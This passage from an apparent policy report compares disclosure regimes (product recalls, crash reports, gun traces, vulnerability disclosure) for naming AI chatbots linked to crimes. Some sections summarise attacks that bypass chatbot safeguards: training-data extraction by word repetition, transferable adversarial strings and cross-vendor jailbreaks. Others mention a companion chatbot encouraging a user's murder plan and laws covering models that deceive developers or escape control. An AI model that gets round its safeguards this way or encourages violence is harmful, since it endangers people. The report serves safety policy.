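2. The CPSC takes "reasonable steps" to make sure that the information is accurate, that publishing it is fair in the circumstances, and that doing so serves the purposes of the Act.
3. If the company says a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the company gets at least five days' notice of the release.
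4. Before the release date, the company can ask a federal court to stop it. The court can do so if the CPSC hasn't taken the reasonable steps. If the CPSC asks for an urgent hearing, the court has 30 days to rule.
5. The CPSC publishes the information, along with the company's comments if the company wants them included.

The CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. It can skip the procedure if it has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product or has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule.

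If the CPSC publishes inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product's safety, the law also requires it to take reasonable steps to publish a retraction "in a manner equivalent to that in which such disclosure was made". An error at a press conference would therefore call for something close to a second press conference, not just a quiet change to a web page.

A stricter rule protects what companies report. Manufacturers have to tell the CPSC about possible hazards, but the agency generally can't publish those reports unless it has filed a complaint, reached a settlement, obtained the company's consent or made a public-health finding. The rule probably exists because companies will report more freely if they don't expect their reports to be made public. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the account it says it volunteered to police after the Florida State University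 shooting.

Congress loosened section 6(b) in 2008 by cutting the notice period from 30 days to 15 (CPSC, 2023). When the CPSC proposed further changes in 2023, the Consumer Federation of America (2023) supported them but said they would leave the main problem in place, because the law had "long delayed and hindered" safety information.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites Fisher-Price's inclined baby sleepers as an example. The CPSC knew of numerous infant deaths linked to the product when it published a warning about inclined sleepers in general, without naming Fisher-Price. Public Citizen infers that section 6(b) was "likely" the reason, but the CPSC did not admit this. In April 2019, Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, using data the CPSC had sent it by mistake with manufacturers' names included. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers within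 days.

The generic warning had much the same fault as the phrase "an AI chat application". Parents learned that a type of product could be dangerous, but not that the one they owned had been linked to deaths.

The CPSC makes the final decision, and companies very rarely go to court to stop it, according to the law firm Mintz (2020). Public Citizen therefore overstates the law when it describes a company's objection as a veto. In April 2021, for instance, after a child's death, the CPSC warned people with small children or pets to stop using a Peloton treadmill. Peloton publicly disputed the warning but recalled the treadmill less than three weeks later. However, an official who expects a long argument with a company may write a generic warning instead. That decision leaves no court record, so the small number of lawsuits doesn't show that section 6(b) has little effect.

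### Complaints from the public

Congress created a faster route in 2008, when it told the CPSC to set up a public database of safety complaints, SaferProducts.gov, which opened in 2011. Consumers, doctors, government agencies and public-safety bodies such as police forces can file reports. Each report must identify the product and its manufacturer and describe the harm. The person filing it must also give contact details and confirm that the information is true to the best of their knowledge, according to the U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database*.

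The CPSC tries to send the report to the manufacturer within five business days, and normally publishes it ten business days after that. The company can add a comment. If it claims that the report is materially inaccurate, publication can be delayed another five business days while the CPSC looks into the claim. The CPSC doesn't otherwise check that the report is true, and the website carries a disclaimer saying so. Section 6(b) still protects hazard reports from manufacturers, so a parent's complaint can appear online within a month while the company's own report about the same fault stays confidential.

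In 2011 the first company to challenge the CPSC's database in court sued under the name Company Doe to keep out a local government agency's report linking its product to a baby's death. A federal judge in Maryland sealed the case, decided that the report was misleading, and barred the CPSC from publishing it. Public Citizen and two other consumer groups then challenged the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the Fourth Circuit ruled that the public had a right to see the judge's decision and the documents behind it, and that fear for its reputation didn't entitle the company to keep its pseudonym or the records sealed. The company was Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers.

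Ergobaby's lawsuit kept an inaccurate report out of the database, but it also publicly linked the company to the report. An AI company that sued to stop the police from naming it would face the same problem, since American courts seldom let a business sue in secret. Advance notice would probably help such a company more by letting it correct the facts privately than by giving it time to sue.

### Crashes involving automated driving

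The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, publishes reports of automated-driving crashes, listed by company, rather than deciding case by case whether to name the carmaker. Companies file these reports under an order that the agency first issued in 2021. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves, such as robotaxis, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver keeps watch.

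A company has to report a crash if the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit. It has five days to report after learning of the crash. Until June 2025 it had only one day for the most serious crashes, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway. Less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles go into monthly reports. Companies must report even if they haven't verified the account or disagree with it.

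NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets anyone download the company's name, the car's make, model and year, the month of the crash and the type of road. Companies can ask the agency to keep three other details confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The public may therefore know whose product was involved but not what it did. For a chatbot, the equivalent confidential details would be the model version and the chat log.

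Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla blacked out 99.9% of its written accounts of crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota blacked out almost none. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons Tesla redacted. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

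Tesla files about 85% of the reports on Level 2 systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert, who is critical of the company, believes its systems also drive more miles than anyone else's, so the total doesn't show that they are more dangerous. NHTSA can't settle the question because it doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive.

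The counts also depend on how quickly a company learns about crashes. A carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data will find more of them than one that waits for customers to complain. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for crashes if they have the technical means, which would stop them from benefiting by not looking.

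A report also does not mean that the automated car was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 filing about a Waymo robotaxi that was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when another car hit it from behind. The crash still counts toward Waymo's total.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants NHTSA to stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems. It argues that the data have limited use without an adjustment for miles driven and that NHTSA underestimates the cost of reporting. But the missing mileage is a better reason to collect mileage data, which carmakers could supply, than to end the reports. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to continue the reports for three more years.

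Some newer laws require AI developers to report certain serious incidents to officials. If authorities published reports like these by company, they would also need each company's number of users and a short account of what the product did.

### Food poisoning outbreaks

American health officials have no equivalent of the 15-day rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has generally named a restaurant or brand when people could use the name to protect themselves. On 22 October 2024, when it knew of 49 cases and one death, it linked an E. coli outbreak to McDonald's Quarter Pounders. Investigators hadn't yet established whether the onions or the beef had caused the illness, but customers could stop eating the burger in the meantime. Sliced onions from a supplier, Taylor Farms, later turned out to be the likely source. When a chatbot app runs on another company's model, officials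 could likewise name the app first and the model's supplier later.

Officials often say less once the danger has passed. In January 2012 the CDC reported that 68 people had caught salmonella in an outbreak that appeared to be over. It associated the outbreak with "Restaurant Chain A", a Mexican-style fast-food chain. Oklahoma's health department had identified the chain as Taco Bell, and the name was soon in the news.

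In late 2024, E. coli linked to romaine lettuce made 89 people ill in 15 states and killed one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closed its investigation without naming the grower or the processor. According to an internal report obtained by NBC News, the FDA withheld the names because none of the contaminated lettuce was still on sale by the time the agency traced the source.

Officials can quickly apply the simple test of whether people can still protect themselves. Under this test, they would have reason to name a companion app that was still encouraging its users to hurt people, but little reason to name ChatGPT once the man who had used it to look up fireworks was dead. The test's weakness is that it covers only immediate danger. If officials don't name a supplier whenever they finish tracing the food too late to protect anyone, shoppers can't avoid suppliers with poor records,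 and suppliers have less reason to fear the next outbreak. Officials also need to be fairly sure of the source, as the mistaken warnings about cucumbers and tomatoes showed.

### Gun traces

Guns are the closest precedent for a product that works as intended but that criminals misuse. When American police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it from the manufacturer to its first retail buyer. Since 2003 Congress has limited the release of these traces through conditions on the ATF's budget, known as the Tiahrt amendments. The ATF can share traces with police and prosecutors for their investigations, but it generally can't give them to the public, and people suing a gun company can't use them as evidence. The ATF still publishes some statistics, such as the number of guns traced in each state.

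Supporters of the limits say that publishing traces could expose undercover investigations and warn traffickers. They also say that a trace doesn't show that the manufacturer or the shop did anything wrong, and that a popular gun or a busy shop will turn up often. The ATF adds that police trace only some of the guns used in crimes, and also trace some that weren't. All these points apply to a list of chatbots found on suspects' phones.

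Opponents, including many big-city mayors, reply that the limits hide the shops that cause most of the trouble. In 2000, before the limits, the ATF reported that about 1% of dealers had sold more than half of the guns it traced to active dealers. In 1999, publicized trace data identified a shop near Milwaukee as the country's leading seller of guns later linked to crime. The owner responded by stopping sales of small, cheap handguns. The public-health researcher Daniel Webster and his colleagues found that the flow of new guns from the shop to criminals then fell by about three-quarters. In a later study, they found that the flow roughly tripled after the Tiahrt limits came in.

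These results come from one shop, and other things changed in Milwaukee during those years. Still, they are some of the most relevant evidence for naming AI products, because publicity changed what the shop sold even though its customers had committed the crimes. They may apply better to AI companies that can close a user's account, as a shop can refuse a sale, than to developers of open-weight models.

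The Tiahrt limits don't stop a sheriff from announcing which rifle a gunman used, so Americans can learn the brand after a notorious shooting. But they can't look up which shops' guns are repeatedly found at crime scenes. Similarly, officials sometimes name the chatbot involved in a single case, but nobody publishes a full count. For guns, the ATF at least has the records to produce one.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's abandoned plan

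The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK, tried to become more open about its investigations but gave up after a year. It had normally announced investigations into firms only in "exceptional circumstances", which its chair, Ashley Alder, told a House of Commons committee "basically means hardly ever". *Our Enforcement Guide and publicising enforcement investigations* (2024) proposed naming firms under investigation whenever the FCA judged it to be in the public interest.

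The FCA argued that early announcements would bring forward witnesses and whistleblowers, reassure the public and deter other firms from the same conduct. Its investigations took 42 months on average in 2023–24, so by the time it announced a penalty, the conduct was years old. It promised to state in most announcements that it had not yet decided whether the firm had done anything wrong, and to tell the public if it later closed the case without action.

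Firms objected most to how little their own interests counted. The FCA had deliberately left harm to the firm off its list of factors and planned to give no more than one business day's notice. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner called the test "almost entirely one-sided" and said that a day left firms almost no opportunity to challenge the decision. TheCityUK's *Our response to FCA CP24/2* warned that the plan would make Britain less attractive to financial businesses. Another law firm, Kingsley Napley, cited a figure that 67% of FCA investigations ended with no further action, so if the FCA had named every firm it investigated, most would have suffered the publicity without facing a penalty.

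The FCA never intended to name every firm, and its more recent record looked better. It told Parliament in March 2025 that none of the investigations it had opened into regulated firms since April 2023 had closed without action. But that record covers only cases that opened and closed within two years, and the weaker cases may still have been open.

In November 2024 the FCA offered a compromise. Harm to the firm would become central to the decision to name it, and firms would get ten business days' notice, plus two more if the FCA decided to go ahead. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) remained "completely opposed". A House of Lords committee concluded that the FCA hadn't made a convincing case, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025). Consumer and whistleblowing groups generally supported more openness, but in March the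 FCA (2025) dropped the plan, citing a "lack of consensus".

The same letter suggests that the plan would have changed little. The FCA had 37 open investigations into regulated or listed firms. Of these, 22 were already public, and it expected two more to reach a public outcome soon. It applied its proposed test to the other 13 and found that seven should stay secret and that it would probably describe two without naming the firm. That left four in which it might have named the firm. With so few cases, both the promised deterrence and the feared damage to London look exaggerated, although firms may have worried more about how a future FCA would use the test.

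The FCA kept the less controversial parts of its plan. It can now confirm an investigation that the firm or another public body has already announced, and it can publish anonymous accounts of the conduct it is investigating, according to Clyde & Co (2025). It also decided to publicise more investigations into unregulated firms, many of them suspected frauds, when this protects consumers. Police could likewise publish an account of how an unnamed chatbot responded to a suspect's questions, which could help other developers fix the same weakness.

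Fairness to the company matters more in the FCA's cases than in most police statements about AI, because the FCA would have been announcing that it suspected the firm itself and not just one of its customers. Florida's announcement of a criminal investigation into OpenAI is a closer parallel, and the FCA's rules would seldom have allowed an official to make it.

### Defects, misuse and chatbots that encourage crime

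Most rules on naming products concern defects. A product is defective if it is dangerous in normal use, like a sleeper in which babies suffocate or a burger contaminated with E. coli. Nobody expects the CPSC to issue a warning about a brand of knife after a stabbing, because the attacker used a working product to hurt someone else. Most known AI cases also involve this kind of deliberate misuse.

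The strongest reason for naming products in outbreaks and recalls is that users can then protect themselves or their families. Parents who learn that an infant sleeper is dangerous can stop using it. That reason is missing in most misuse cases. When a bomber uses a chatbot, the people in danger are strangers who may never have used it, and deleting the app would not make them safer. Supporters of naming therefore have to rely on other reasons, such as open justice or pressure on the company, and the Milwaukee gun shop is better evidence for the second than any recall.

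The accuracy rules carry over more easily, because officials can identify the wrong product whether or not it has a defect. Police could tell the company before naming it, include its reply, and correct a mistake as prominently as they made it. Fifteen days' notice would often be too long, since reporters want answers on the day of an attack. A company may need only a few hours to confirm which product a suspect used, but much longer to check a claim about what the product told him over several months.

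Product-safety law also covers some misuse that a manufacturer should expect. Since 1994, the CPSC has required disposable cigarette lighters to be hard for young children to operate. A lighter without a working child-resistant mechanism is faulty even if it lights properly and a child misused it to start a fire. A chatbot's safeguards have a similar purpose. If a suspect spent days finding ways around them, the case looks like ordinary misuse. If he asked a plain question that the company says its product refuses, and got a full answer, the safeguard failed and other users could probably get the same answer. The comparison is imperfect because an adult who plans a murder is far more to blame than a child with a lighter.

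When a chatbot encourages a user's criminal plan, the case falls between product defect and misuse. Jaswant Singh Chail was using Replika for companionship, its intended purpose, when it reassured him about his plan to kill the Queen. He was a danger to someone else, but the product may also have harmed him.

One way to classify such a case is to find out whether the chatbot would treat other people the same way. If it tends to agree with whatever a distressed user proposes, the fault resembles a contaminated batch of food, because other users are at risk now and their families could act on a warning. If it encouraged violence only because the suspect had told it to play an accomplice in a story, a warning would help few other people. Police can't tell which of these happened from the suspect's phone alone. Someone has to test the same version of the product with other conversations, and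 the developer can usually do that faster than a detective.

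## How security researchers disclose a flaw in a named product

Security researchers often depend on a company to confirm and fix a flaw they have found, and they have argued for decades about how long to wait for the company to act. If they publish a flaw in a web browser immediately, criminals may exploit it before the maker can fix it, but the maker may do nothing if no one else is told. Many researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately first and the public after a fixed time.

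### From private report to public notice

A typical disclosure has four steps:

1. The researcher sends the company a private report that identifies the product, explains how to reproduce the flaw and gives a date for publication.
2. The company checks the report and writes a repair, called a patch.
3. The company releases the patch, and users install it.
4. The researcher publishes the details, usually after the patch is out, but sometimes without one because the deadline has passed.

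CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the repair requires a change to an industry standard. CERT/CC tells companies its plans before it publishes, and posts their statements alongside its own notice even if they dispute its assessment. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the company, so a company can't postpone publication by not replying.

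Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Its researchers had previously let companies choose the publication date for over a decade, and many repairs took more than six months while some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Companies have done better with deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension, which the team grants when a patch is nearly ready. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of other researchers' reports that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

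Project Zero rewards companies that meet its 90-day deadline by waiting 30 days after the patch to publish the details. If a company releases a patch on day 85, Project Zero publishes on day 115. If the company has no patch and no extension, Project Zero publishes on day 90. The deadline is seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

### Naming the product without the method

On 29 July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It also publishes the name of the company or open-source project, the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details until the usual time. Willis (2025), who announced the change for the team, called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He argued that any moderately complex system has flaws, so attackers learn little from hearing that someone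 has found another.

The early notice is meant for companies that build on other companies' products. A chipmaker may fix its software months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update, and the phone's owner is at risk until then. If the phone maker knows about a reported flaw in the chip, it can ask the chipmaker about it and prepare. AI products are built the same way. FoloToy's talking bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a public notice that someone had reported a weak safeguard in GPT-4o would have alerted FoloToy and every other deployer of that model without showing anyone how to defeat the safeguard.

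The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, three flaws in Samsung's image-handling software that the team reported on 28 October, with a deadline of 26 January 2027. By 3 November, companies had fixed or otherwise closed 57 of the team's 2026 reports, all but three within 90 days. Six others were past their deadline without a fix. Five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team doesn't seem to treat its employer more leniently.

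It is too early to tell whether the trial is getting repairs to users faster. The list has a column for the date when the first user's device was protected, but it reads "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

### A warning that named no algorithm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said that the public faced no immediate threat. They had told the US government before the announcement.

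Naming the algorithm here would probably reveal more than naming a product does on Project Zero's list. "Samsung's image-handling software" covers a great deal of code, but a cryptographic algorithm is a short piece of published mathematics, and anyone who knew which one was flawed could use a comparable AI model to examine it. No single company can release a patch, because banks, browser makers and governments all have to replace the algorithm in their own systems, which can take years.

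The companies could also give useful advice without naming the algorithm. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and that both companies would finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. Other organisations can make the same switch without knowing which older algorithm is weak.

Withholding the name still did harm. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), which also relayed a Financial Times report that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Such denials reassure people who rely on the algorithm, but each one also leaves attackers fewer algorithms to consider.

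The vague wording in the Palm Springs case is harder to defend on these grounds. Prosecutors withheld the product's name, referring only to "an AI chat application", but didn't offer any advice that users of every chatbot could follow.

### Flaws that attackers already use

The closest security precedent for naming a product implicated in a crime is a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The catalogue lists flaws that attackers are already exploiting and names the affected products. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have an identification number from the CVE program, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and users must have a clear remedy, such as installing an update or removing the product.

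CISA counts failed attacks as evidence, but not researchers' demonstrations. If it applied the same rule to chatbots, the GAO auditors' successful tests would not have put any product on the list. Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT would have met the evidence condition but not the remedy condition, because other users had nothing to fix.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue held 1,484 flaws at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between January and 27 November 2026, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* put the total at 1,814 in early December. Some entries concern AI software. In May 2026, CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, which connects programs to many companies' language models, according to drewcam's *Vulnerabilities & Known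 Exploited Vulnerabilities*. That page also shows that Microsoft accounted for 370 of the 1,590 entries at the time, about four times as many as Apple, though popular products appear more often in the catalogue, as they do in counts of chatbot crimes.

Federal agencies used to have to repair every listed flaw by a set date. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced that rule with one under which agencies repair the riskiest flaws first, and warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. According to ExecutiveGov, the risk is now judged on four factors: whether the flaw is listed, whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can fully automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain.

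In Europe the company has to report the problem itself. Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), manufacturers of software and connected devices must tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act's other requirements, which start in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the deadlines:

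- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. Manufacturers file them on a website that is open and was upgraded on 4 November, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

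Under the Act, the manufacturer must inform affected users, and if it fails to do so in time, a national team may inform them instead, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*. Another article, also reproduced by Prighter, lets a national team inform the public about a severe incident after consulting the manufacturer. It may do so if public awareness is necessary to prevent or limit the incident, or if disclosure is "otherwise in the public interest". This is a form of conditional naming, though the second condition is broad enough to cover almost any case an official considers important.

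Few crimes planned with a chatbot would trigger these duties. The Act is about attacks on a product's own security, and a user who persuades a chatbot to explain explosives hasn't necessarily broken into anything. The duties would be much more likely to apply if someone hijacked an agent to steal data.

### What publicity does to patches, attacks and share prices

Publicity seems to make companies repair their products faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. It found that disclosure made a company that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If a company has a 1% chance each day of finishing a patch for a secret flaw, the patch will take 100 days on average. If publicity raises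 the daily chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days.

Companies also responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw. An official source may therefore put more pressure on a company than a blog post does, which is some reason for authorities to name products instead of leaving it to journalists. But CERT/CC may also handle flaws that companies would have taken more seriously anyway.

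The evidence on attacks is weaker. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. Any attempt to use one is therefore suspicious. They checked the traffic from nine observation periods in 2002 and 2003 for attacks on 328 known flaws and found attacks on only 44.

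In a simple comparison, attacks on an unpatched flaw rose by 0.74 per computer per day after it was published, relative to attacks on flaws that were still secret. That figure appears to contain a sign error. Between two of the periods, average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the change was entered as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect would be about 0.25. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws gave an even smaller increase, about 0.11. Publishing probably did lead to more attacks, but the size of the increase can't be estimated precisely from this study.

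It also found that attackers learned from patches. When a company published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Attackers can work out what a flaw was by studying what its patch changes.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks spread faster and reached more targets when a flaw was fully disclosed than when disclosure was more limited. According to a summary of the study in seminar notes from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, because attackers both started and stopped earlier.

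In both studies, the public got technical information about the flaw as well as the product's name, so the studies are a better guide to the risk of publishing a chat log than to the risk of naming ChatGPT. Project Zero's trial could provide evidence about the risk of naming alone if someone measured attacks on the named products during the weeks when only the name was public.

Disclosure can also affect a company's share price. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Telang and Wattal found that companies lost about 0.6% of their value on average after news of a flaw, relative to what the wider market would have predicted. The loss was larger for small companies and those in competitive markets, and when the flaw was severe or had no patch ready.

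A loss of 0.6% is $600 million for a company worth $100 billion, which would pay for a good deal of safety work. The finding that small companies suffer more fits the earlier prediction that naming has the least effect on the market leader. But the announcements were about flaws in the companies' own products. Investors might react little to news that a criminal had used a chatbot to look up fireworks, and much more strongly to news that it had coached a killer, because the second could lead to lawsuits.

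### How weak safeguards differ from software bugs

A chatbot's safeguards are harder to repair than an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can often fix completely by changing a few lines of code. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it would eventually start printing text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. OpenAI could block that request, but the memorised text was still in the model, and someone else might find another way to get it out.

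Even after a large improvement, a determined user may be likely to get a chatbot to answer a dangerous question. Suppose a developer cuts the chance that its chatbot will answer such a question from 60% to 2%. If each attempt is independent, a user who asks 50 times still has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Under a 90-day deadline, the researcher and the developer would have to agree beforehand on how often the chatbot can still answer before the flaw counts as fixed. Otherwise, the developer could announce a fix on day 89 that the researcher defeats on day 91.

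Rival products may share the same weakness. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two ways to bypass safeguards on several competing services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC could name them together because the researchers had tested them all. Police usually know only about the product their suspect used. If they name only that one, competing companies may not realise they need to check their own.

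Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so publishing the method of attack never becomes safe. Attackers can also use these copies to develop attacks that work on other models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of apparent gibberish that defeated safeguards, then found that some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. For open-weight models, security practice gives police a reason to withhold the method indefinitely, and perhaps the version too, but less reason to withhold the developer's name.

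A crime also differs from a reported bug because someone has already been hurt. Researchers keep a flaw secret partly in the hope that no attacker knows about it, and after a crime at least one person does. That is why CERT/CC and Project Zero move faster once attacks have begun. For an official copying their timetable, the seven-day deadline therefore fits better than the 90-day one. The comparison isn't exact, because an exploited browser flaw endangers everyone who uses the browser, while the only person who used ChatGPT to prepare the Las Vegas explosion was dead.

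Unlike a flaw that a researcher finds before anyone exploits it, a crime also has victims, and they and their families have a claim to an explanation. They may want to know which product the attacker used even if the developer fixed it the same day.

In some cases there may be no flaw. OpenAI said in both the Las Vegas and Florida cases that ChatGPT had given information that was already public. Project Zero has a rule for companies that deny a problem. If a company says it won't issue a patch, the team immediately publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the company's response, because it no longer thinks keeping the report secret protects users. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its chatbot worked as intended can't also ask police for three months to fix it. Police would still have reason to withhold the prompts, which could help an imitator whether or not the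 developer admits a flaw.

### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

Someone who finds a flaw in a browser usually knows where to report it, but the route is less clear for chatbots. Researchers who test a chatbot's safeguards may also be breaking the developer's terms of use, and some keep quiet because they fear losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

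"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, proposes that researchers use a standard form that records, among other things, the version of the system, how to reproduce the flaw and which of the developer's policies it breaks. It asks developers to set up disclosure programmes for a wide range of flaws, covering both safety problems and conventional security bugs, and to promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. It also calls for a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect, since other companies' systems may share a flaw that a researcher has reported only to OpenAI.

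Developers have taken up parts of the second proposal. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded attempts to get round ChatGPT's safeguards, saying that such problems are rarely separate bugs that can be fixed directly. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions, in this case about weapons of mass destruction. Later that year OpenAI offered the same sum to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry.

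These programmes were narrower than what Longpre and colleagues had asked for. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the replies and their findings, so outsiders might never learn what they found. Google, by contrast, opened a reward programme for AI products in October 2025 that covers attacks that make a product leak data or take unauthorised actions. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which Google asks people to report through the product's feedback button.

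A partial version of the coordination centre exists only for companies. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats with one another. Neither the police nor a small deployer like FoloToy belongs to the Forum.

The standard form may be the easiest proposal for police to borrow. A detective with a suspect's chat log could fill in the product, the dates, the questions and the answers, then send the form to the developer. The developer could add the model version and test whether the same questions still get the same answers. GAO did something similar when it discussed its prompts with one of the developers whose products it had tested.

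## Rules for naming on conditions, applied to three cases

A detective can ask a developer to fill in a form about a suspect's chats, but the developer can usually decline unless a court orders it to answer. AI laws require developers to report some incidents to the government, but the American laws leave out almost every crime a person might plan with a chatbot and keep the reports out of public records.

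### What AI law already requires

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2028 |
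| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally, but with little to apply to before December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death | No public notice required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No public notice required |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or injury, after someone tampers with or steals a model or after its developer loses control of it. The third is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Only the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk", could cover a crime planned with a chatbot, and it has two demanding conditions:

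- A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting meets neither condition. Even a shooting that killed 60 people would fall outside California's law if the gunman had only asked a chatbot about rifles. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. OpenAI made a similar argument in its defence in the Las Vegas and Florida cases.

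SB 53 requires developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a user who describes a planned shooting. The state's reporting form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to include the model version.

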